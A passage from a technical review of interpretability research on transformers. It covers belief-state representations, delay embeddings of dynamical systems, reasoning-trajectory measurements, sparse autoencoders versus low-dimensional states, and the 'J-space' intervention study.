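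This is stronger evidence than a fitted map, because the theory also predicts the weights and the intermediate result. The fractal also appeared in a principal component analysis of the activations, which does not use the known beliefs, although the researchers sometimes rotated the axes slightly to match the theory. An unsupervised method could therefore have found the state in a case this simple. However, the network recalculates each belief from the whole context instead of applying the closed rule that the beliefs obey.

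### Beliefs about several processes at once

The number of hidden states grows quickly when several things vary at once. Suppose two independent processes have two hidden states each, and the belief that each process is in its first state is 0.7 for one and 0.4 for the other. The four joint states then have probabilities of 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. Storing these takes three dimensions, because they sum to 1, but the two original beliefs are enough to calculate all four.

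In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents parallel processes jointly or separately. They ran five processes, each with a three-dimensional latent space, and gave each of the 432 combinations of outputs its own token. The transformer received only the token numbers, which did not show that each token combined five outputs. A joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate representations need 5 × 2 = 10 in total.

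After training, 11 principal components explained 95% of the variance in the activations. The theory predicts 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for joint ones. The main model represented each token with only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint representation, but models with up to 480 gave similar results. The model also represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Joint beliefs that are products of separate ones have an intrinsic dimension of at most 10 in either representation. Training reduced the embedding dimension to about 10 as well, which makes the variables much easier to find with linear methods.

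Separate beliefs lose information if the processes are not independent given the tokens. Shai and colleagues created this situation by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer doesn't know which tokens were replaced, and a replacement carries no information about any of the five processes, so the beliefs about them become correlated. The networks still began by compressing their activations to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. A low dimension early in training can therefore reflect what is easy to learn rather than what the data require.

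*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to processes that respond to each other's outputs, and also includes interventions. It proves that beliefs about two such processes stay separable if they start out independent. In a transformer trained on the joint output, a linear map recovered both sets of beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

They then replaced the part of the activations that represented one process's belief with the belief from a different sequence. If the network uses this representation, its prediction should change to the one Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and this target, and mixtures of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. Few studies of transformers have passed an intervention test with such an exact target. But the test covers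 only the next token, so it doesn't show whether later beliefs would change correctly, and Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer every process they tried.

### Rebuilding a physical state from past measurements

Beliefs are probabilities because the hidden process is random. If the process is deterministic and the measurements are exact, past measurements can often reveal the state itself, as two video frames do for the pendulum.

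Delay embedding generalises this idea. Instead of measuring all the variables of a system, one records a single quantity y and uses a list of its successive values:

(y(t), y(t−1), y(t−2), …, y(t−k))

Floris Takens proved that, under suitable conditions, each point on the system's attractor corresponds to a different list if the lists are long enough. For a smooth attractor of dimension m, 2m + 1 values suffice. In the Lorenz system, for example, the past values of one variable can be used in place of the other two variables.

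A mass on a spring shows how it works. If its position is y, its velocity is v and it oscillates at frequency ω, its position a time τ earlier was

y(t−τ) = y(t) cos ωτ − (v(t)/ω) sin ωτ

One can solve this for v(t), so two positions determine the full state unless τ is a multiple of half a period. In that case, sin ωτ = 0 and the earlier position adds no information.

A transformer that receives a window of past measurements could do the same. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to predict the next measurement. The systems included oscillators, a reaction-diffusion equation and a fluid flow. In some cases the transformer received only part of the state, such as an oscillator's position without its velocity.

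For nonlinear systems, they found that attention can act as an adaptive delay embedding. It combines past measurements into a substitute for the missing state, and the feed-forward network then calculates the next step. This requires a long enough window and enough latent variables. The order of the measurements can also matter. For example, if a mass is measured at positions 0.8 and 0.9, whether it is moving outwards or inwards depends on which measurement came first. Attention can't distinguish the order of past measurements without a positional encoding, which marks each one's place in the window.

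The method failed on some linear systems when only attention and a linear output were available. For the mass on a spring with 12 measurements per period, the exact rule for the next one is

y(t+1) = 1.73·y(t) − y(t−1)

The two coefficients have opposite signs because the rule has to extrapolate from the last change. Attention weights are never negative and add up to one, so a single head forms a weighted average of past measurements. The linear output can rescale this average or reverse its sign, but it can't give one measurement a positive coefficient and another a negative one. Duthé and colleagues found that this makes the predictions too smooth.

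This limit applies to a very restricted network. Piotrowski and colleagues describe how several attention heads together can represent an influence that alternates in sign, and an ordinary transformer also has residual connections and feed-forward networks. Delay coordinates are only one of many possible sets of state variables, so even a successful reconstruction does not show which variables govern the system.

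### Measurements of reasoning trajectories

Natural language would have far more hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions, as Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, so a network could hold beliefs about them only in compressed form. Keeping a separate belief about each independent process would save much of the space. A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for beliefs about 2,048 independent three-state processes, which together have 3²⁰⁴⁸ joint states. But nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot calculate the correct beliefs and look for them. Most have instead measured the path of a model's activations while it writes out its reasoning. *Chaos in reason* calls this a horizontal trajectory, which follows the newest token at a fixed layer, as opposed to a vertical one through the layers.

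In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) analysed more than 25,000 such trajectories from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For legal problems, the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one. It stayed at 501 for mathematics and changed only from 237 to 235 for science. Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallizes" in larger models. But the repeated value of 501 may be a ceiling in the calculation, which could have hidden a change in mathematics. The Levina-Bickel estimate was about 20 to 25 in all domains for both models.

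Anderson also reports that successive steps had a cosine similarity of about −0.4 everywhere, and interprets this as a universal oscillation in transformer reasoning. But unrelated states would produce nearly the same number. The steps h(1) − h(0) and h(2) − h(1) share the state h(1) with opposite signs, so if the three states are independent draws from one distribution, the expected similarity is about −0.5. If the correlation between states instead falls by a factor of ρ with each token, the similarity is about

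−(1 − ρ)/2

A value of −0.4 then corresponds to ρ = 0.2. The simplest explanation, which doesn't require an oscillation, is that the final layer's vector changes a lot from token to token.

Anderson also trained a network to predict the final state of a trajectory from its first state and first step. On unseen legal problems, a trained decoder read the correct answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, about 10 percentage points better than the baselines. This suggests that the start of the trajectory contains some information about the answer. The network does not provide a rule for the steps in between.

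Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, begin with a rule, but they assume it. They describe the state h as moving downhill on a landscape V while the context pushes it:

dh/dt = −∇V(h) + g(h, u)

where u is the context. They acknowledge that V and its attractors are theoretical constructs that they do not derive from the model's weights. What they measure are the average distance between successive states, how well the states form clusters, and how long loops and separate groups of points persist as one joins points at increasing distances. Over 1,080 runs with six models, all three measures were related to the quality of the text after they accounted for the sampling settings.

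The last two measures, which concern clusters and loops, do not depend on the order of the states, so neither can provide evidence about dynamics. Zhang and colleagues report that the clusters were clearer in the original trajectories than in trajectories with shuffled time steps, but shuffling leaves the set of points unchanged, so by their definition the scores should be the same. Clusters also need not be attractors. A model that writes about three topics may produce three groups of states even if nothing draws a displaced state back to its group.

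### Models that predict the next step

Testing for a rule of change requires fitting one and predicting steps that it has not seen. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, did this with about 40,000 transitions between sentences, from eight language models. They took the final layer's vector h at the end of each sentence and discarded very small steps. Their model switches between four regimes, each with its own linear rule:

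h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + noise

V now holds 40 principal directions, z is the current regime, and M_z and b_z are that regime's coefficients. The regime changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the current regime.

On unseen trajectories, the model predicted the next state with an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear map. The linear map is a reasonable baseline because it can copy the previous state if that is the best prediction. The 40 directions contained only about half of the variance, and Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 partly for convenience. The model is therefore a useful approximation, but there is no evidence that 40 variables form a complete state.

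Their misinformation experiment came closest to a test over many steps. They inserted misleading prompts into chains of reasoning about 50 sentences long and repeatedly measured how likely the language model was to call the false claim true. A version with three regimes predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would accept the claim at the end. Their table lists 55% for a linear model and 68% for a recurrent network, but the text gives higher figures for the baselines.

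*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan et al., 2026) uses a similar model to compare language models before and after training for reasoning. An encoder learns to give nearby sentences similar codes, and a second model describes how the codes change by switching among a few linear rules, called regimes. This switching model predicted the next code better than a single linear rule did. In all four pairs of language models, the reasoning version had more distinctive patterns of switching. Despite the title, the regimes did not always last longer after reasoning training. The chance of staying in a regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for Llama-8B but barely changed for Qwen-14B, from 0.78 to 0.77.

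Harrasse and colleagues infer each regime from the whole trajectory, including the step that the regime is then used to predict, which can make the predictions look better than they are. For example, if a quantity moves up or down by one at random, its steps are unpredictable, yet "up" and "down" regimes assigned with hindsight would predict every step perfectly. In one of the paper's controls, assigning the regimes at random ruined the predictions, but it would do so in this example too, so the control does not rule out the problem. Another control is more reassuring because the regimes predicted worse than a single linear rule after the researchers shuffled the sentences. Carson and Reisizadeh define their regime probabilities from past states only, but they calculate them with an algorithm that normally uses later states as well.

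The encoder also has no decoder, so good predictions of its codes do not show that the codes contain enough information to reconstruct the activations. To test whether the regimes affect reasoning, Harrasse and colleagues nudged the activations of a base model towards the transitions of its reasoning version. The base model then did better on hard problems it had consistently failed.

They also used the regimes to choose between partial solutions. Their method generates the first quarter of each of four solutions, keeps the most promising one, and later compares its result with some fresh attempts. It was more accurate than a majority vote over complete solutions in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. Hindsight is less of a concern here because the method judges each partial solution before its later steps exist. But the score combines the regimes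 with other measures, and several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs, so it is unclear how much the regimes contributed.

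## Low-dimensional states and sparse features compared

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the most popular tools for decomposing language models without labelled data are sparse autoencoders and their relatives. Instead of looking for a few state variables, these methods usually describe an activation vector with more numbers than it contains.

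### Two ways to restrict a code

A compressing autoencoder minimises ‖D(E(x)) − x‖² with fewer latent variables than x has entries. A sparse autoencoder, in the form given by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, minimises

‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λR(z), with every zᵢ ≥ 0

Here zᵢ is a latent variable, dᵢ is its direction in the space of activations, and R(z) discourages non-zero latent variables. R can be the sum of the zᵢ, or a rule that at most k of them are non-zero. Each dᵢ has length one, because otherwise the network could reduce the sum by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ.

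The narrow layer therefore limits how many numbers the code contains, while R limits how many are non-zero at once. In the two-number code for Llama, both numbers describe every state. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, might have a latent variable that is non-zero only where the text mentions giraffes.

The superposition hypothesis is the reason to use so many latent variables. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at a time. For example, three feature directions fit in a plane at angles of 120°. If only one feature is active, the direction of the state shows which one, and its length shows how strongly. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the state is zero. PCA finds only two directions in this plane, because it can't find more directions than there are dimensions.

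### Sixteen thousand features, fifty at a time

Suppose a model has 16,000 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and 50 of them are active in each state. A list of the 50 active features and their strengths then describes the state. There are about 10^146 possible sets of 50, so identifying the active set takes about 484 bits. This description is short, but its entries can refer to different features in different states. The first entry might be the strength of "giraffe" in one state and of "Latin" in another.

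Fifty fixed coordinates can't represent all the states that 50 active features can, as the three directions in the plane show. With one feature active at a time, the states form three rays that meet at zero, and a position along each ray takes only one number. But if a continuous encoder maps all three rays onto a single line, two can occupy opposite sides of zero, and the third must overlap one of them. With 50 active features, any of 15,950 others can take over when one fades to zero, but 50 continuous coordinates can represent only one of these replacements without overlap.

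Near a typical state, only the 50 strengths vary, so the intrinsic dimension is 50. If the feature directions span the whole space, the embedding dimension is 4,096.

In principle, 100 fixed weighted sums of all the features would be enough to tell the states apart. Two states with 50 active features each differ in at most 100 features, so 100 sums with random weights almost certainly distinguish every pair. However, some very different states would have nearly identical sums, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable. The sums would also not be plausible governing variables, because each would mix all 16,000 features.

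### Known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders often reconstruct activations poorly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latent variables, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A linear function of the original activation can predict much of the reconstruction error, so the error is not purely random.

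Adding latent variables reduces the error, but in the limit every data point gets its own latent variable. Even before that, a larger dictionary (the set of directions dᵢ) tends to split a feature into narrower ones. The researcher chooses the number of latent variables, so it can't be used to count the network's own variables.

The features also depend on the training data. Autoencoders trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had them. Finally, Sharkey and colleagues point out that the method describes activations, not the mechanisms that produce them, so knowing which 50 features are active doesn't provide a rule for predicting which 50 will be active next.

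### Giraffes or fifty numbers

Several researchers argued about this difference in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. John Wentworth wrote that the field should look for a relatively small set of variables that almost completely determine some others, so that one can ignore everything else. Rohin Shah replied that the field was already doing this, and gave sparse autoencoders as an example.

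Lucius Bushnaq disagreed. He takes a low-dimensional summary to be a fixed set of variables, fewer than the layer has entries, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses more variables than the layer has entries. Neel Nanda asked why a few non-zero latent variables would not count as a low-dimensional summary. In the example above, Nanda would count only the 50 non-zero latent variables, while Bushnaq would count all 16,000.

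Bushnaq then described an imaginary network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty use these numbers to draw the picture. He guessed that a sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would find "giraffe" and "elephant", and with a larger dictionary "fat giraffe". But these layers only do geometry with the fifty numbers. If someone set the numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. A feature that makes sense to people may therefore reflect a pattern in the data rather than a variable the network computes with.

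In a partial test, Sam Marks and his collaborators trained sparse autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70m, then on the same model with randomised weights. Most features of the random network showed no pattern, and the best of them responded to single words. The trained network's features looked much easier to interpret, so they can't come from the text alone. This doesn't answer Bushnaq's objection, because his drawing network is also trained and would yield clear animal features.

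### Many tasks, few variables in each

The commenter nostalgebraist accepted the example for a network with one task but argued that language models are different because they can do a huge number of things, but only roughly one at a time. A code with separate coordinates for every task would need far more coordinates than the activations have. It would also waste most of them on impossible combinations, such as the height of an animal in a drawing together with the mood of a Latin verb.

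The main argument against a single low-dimensional state for a whole language model is that the model has to represent many unrelated facts, which a few coordinates can't keep separate. But a few variables might be enough within one task.

For example, suppose the 16,000 features from the earlier count belong to 320 tasks with 50 variables each, and the model does one task at a time. A compressing autoencoder trained on a single task could find its 50 variables. A sparse autoencoder trained on all the tasks could find every task's variables, and nostalgebraist argues that a limited dictionary encourages this. A dictionary of 16,000 latent variables has room for 50 per task, but a thousand animal-like features per task would take 320,000.

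Researchers can't tell from sparsity alone whether a model is organised this way. In both versions of the example, 50 of 16,000 features are active. If the features are grouped by task, only 320 sets of active features ever occur, and identifying one takes about 8 bits, compared with 484 bits if any 50 features can occur together. Researchers would therefore have to study which features are active together.

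Results from small networks support the claim about single tasks. The transformer that tracked five random processes represented its beliefs in about ten dimensions, and rank-one models could replace some recurrent networks. These results show that a task can have a compact solution, but because the networks had learned nothing else, they don't show that a large language model keeps such a solution for each of its tasks.

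Low-rank weights are weaker evidence of a low-dimensional state. Bushnaq pointed out that engineers can often replace a model's weight matrices with low-rank approximations, which would not work if the model needed every direction. Nanda thought that the approximations work because of superposition. Either way, a low-rank matrix shows only that one operation reads few directions. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional state, 32 layers that each read a different set of 128 directions could together use all 4,096 dimensions.

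### Features with more than one dimension

Sparse autoencoders give each feature a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. Bhalla and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the days of the week form a cycle and colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running around it. They used PCA to plot these shapes from sentences that differed only in the day or the colour. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that a linear map can recover the positions of objects in the sky from the leading principal components of seven open models. The median error was between 12° and 21° in six of the seven.

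Features with more than one dimension may be a minority. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) finds that much of the structure in language models is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a ring of weekdays in two ways. It can *capture* the ring with a small group of latent variables whose directions span the ring's plane, using the same group for every day. Or it can *tile* the ring with latent variables that each cover one stretch, such as Wednesday. Tiling activates fewer latent variables at a time, but no single one shows that Thursday comes after Wednesday. A compressing autoencoder trained only on weekdays could instead describe the ring with two numbers.

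Bhalla and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders mix the two solutions, so that many overlapping latent variables describe the same shape. In simulated data with known shapes, the autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four latent variables were active, matching the sparsity built into the test. With other settings, the researchers could still recover the shapes by grouping latent variables according to which ones tended to be active together and which ones tended not to be.

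Researchers disagree about how to interpret the curves. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that single-direction features can reproduce them, and reproduces the ring of months with twelve such features. It attributes the ring to correlations between the features' activations. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the weekdays form a ring.

A picture of a ring doesn't show whether the model uses position on the ring as a variable, so Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which shows that these directions affect the output. But a network's probabilities are continuous in its activations, so some smooth change would occur even if the days were separate features. A stricter test would move activations from Monday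 to Thursday by two routes, one along the curve and one straight across, and check whether the model's answers pass through Tuesday and Wednesday only on the curved route.

### A small share of the variance

Another argument against a compact global state is that directions with little variance can determine the output. An autoencoder trained on squared error may drop these directions because losing them adds little to the error. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provides the most direct evidence, mainly from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

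They begin with the average effect of a small change at layer l on the final layer:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_l(t)

The average covers 1,000 texts, all token positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J_l by the matrix that converts final states into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the state along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later.

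The *J-space* consists of all the states built by adding a few of these directions with non-negative weights. It is sparse, like the set of states with 50 of 16,000 features active, but it is not a low-dimensional subspace. There are more directions than dimensions, and in the middle layers they span most of the residual stream. In a typical middle-layer state, about 25 directions were active, and they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. A code that lost all of this part could still explain about 90% of the variance.

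The number 25 doesn't mean that the model holds 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 on the list were present after the model had read only the first few.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the small part matters by using questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spider" with "ant" along these two directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. The method produced the intended answer 70% of the time across 50 such questions.

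They also estimated each intermediate concept's direction without using J_l, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space typically held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the figure for the remainder fell to 6%.

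The part inside the J-space should have some advantage, because the researchers chose the J-space directions for their effect on later words. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the swap to "ant" didn't simply insert the answer, "6", and that the model still had to compute the number of legs.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that kept it writing in Spanish must have been outside the J-space, so the J-space is not a complete state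 of the model, even for a single passage.
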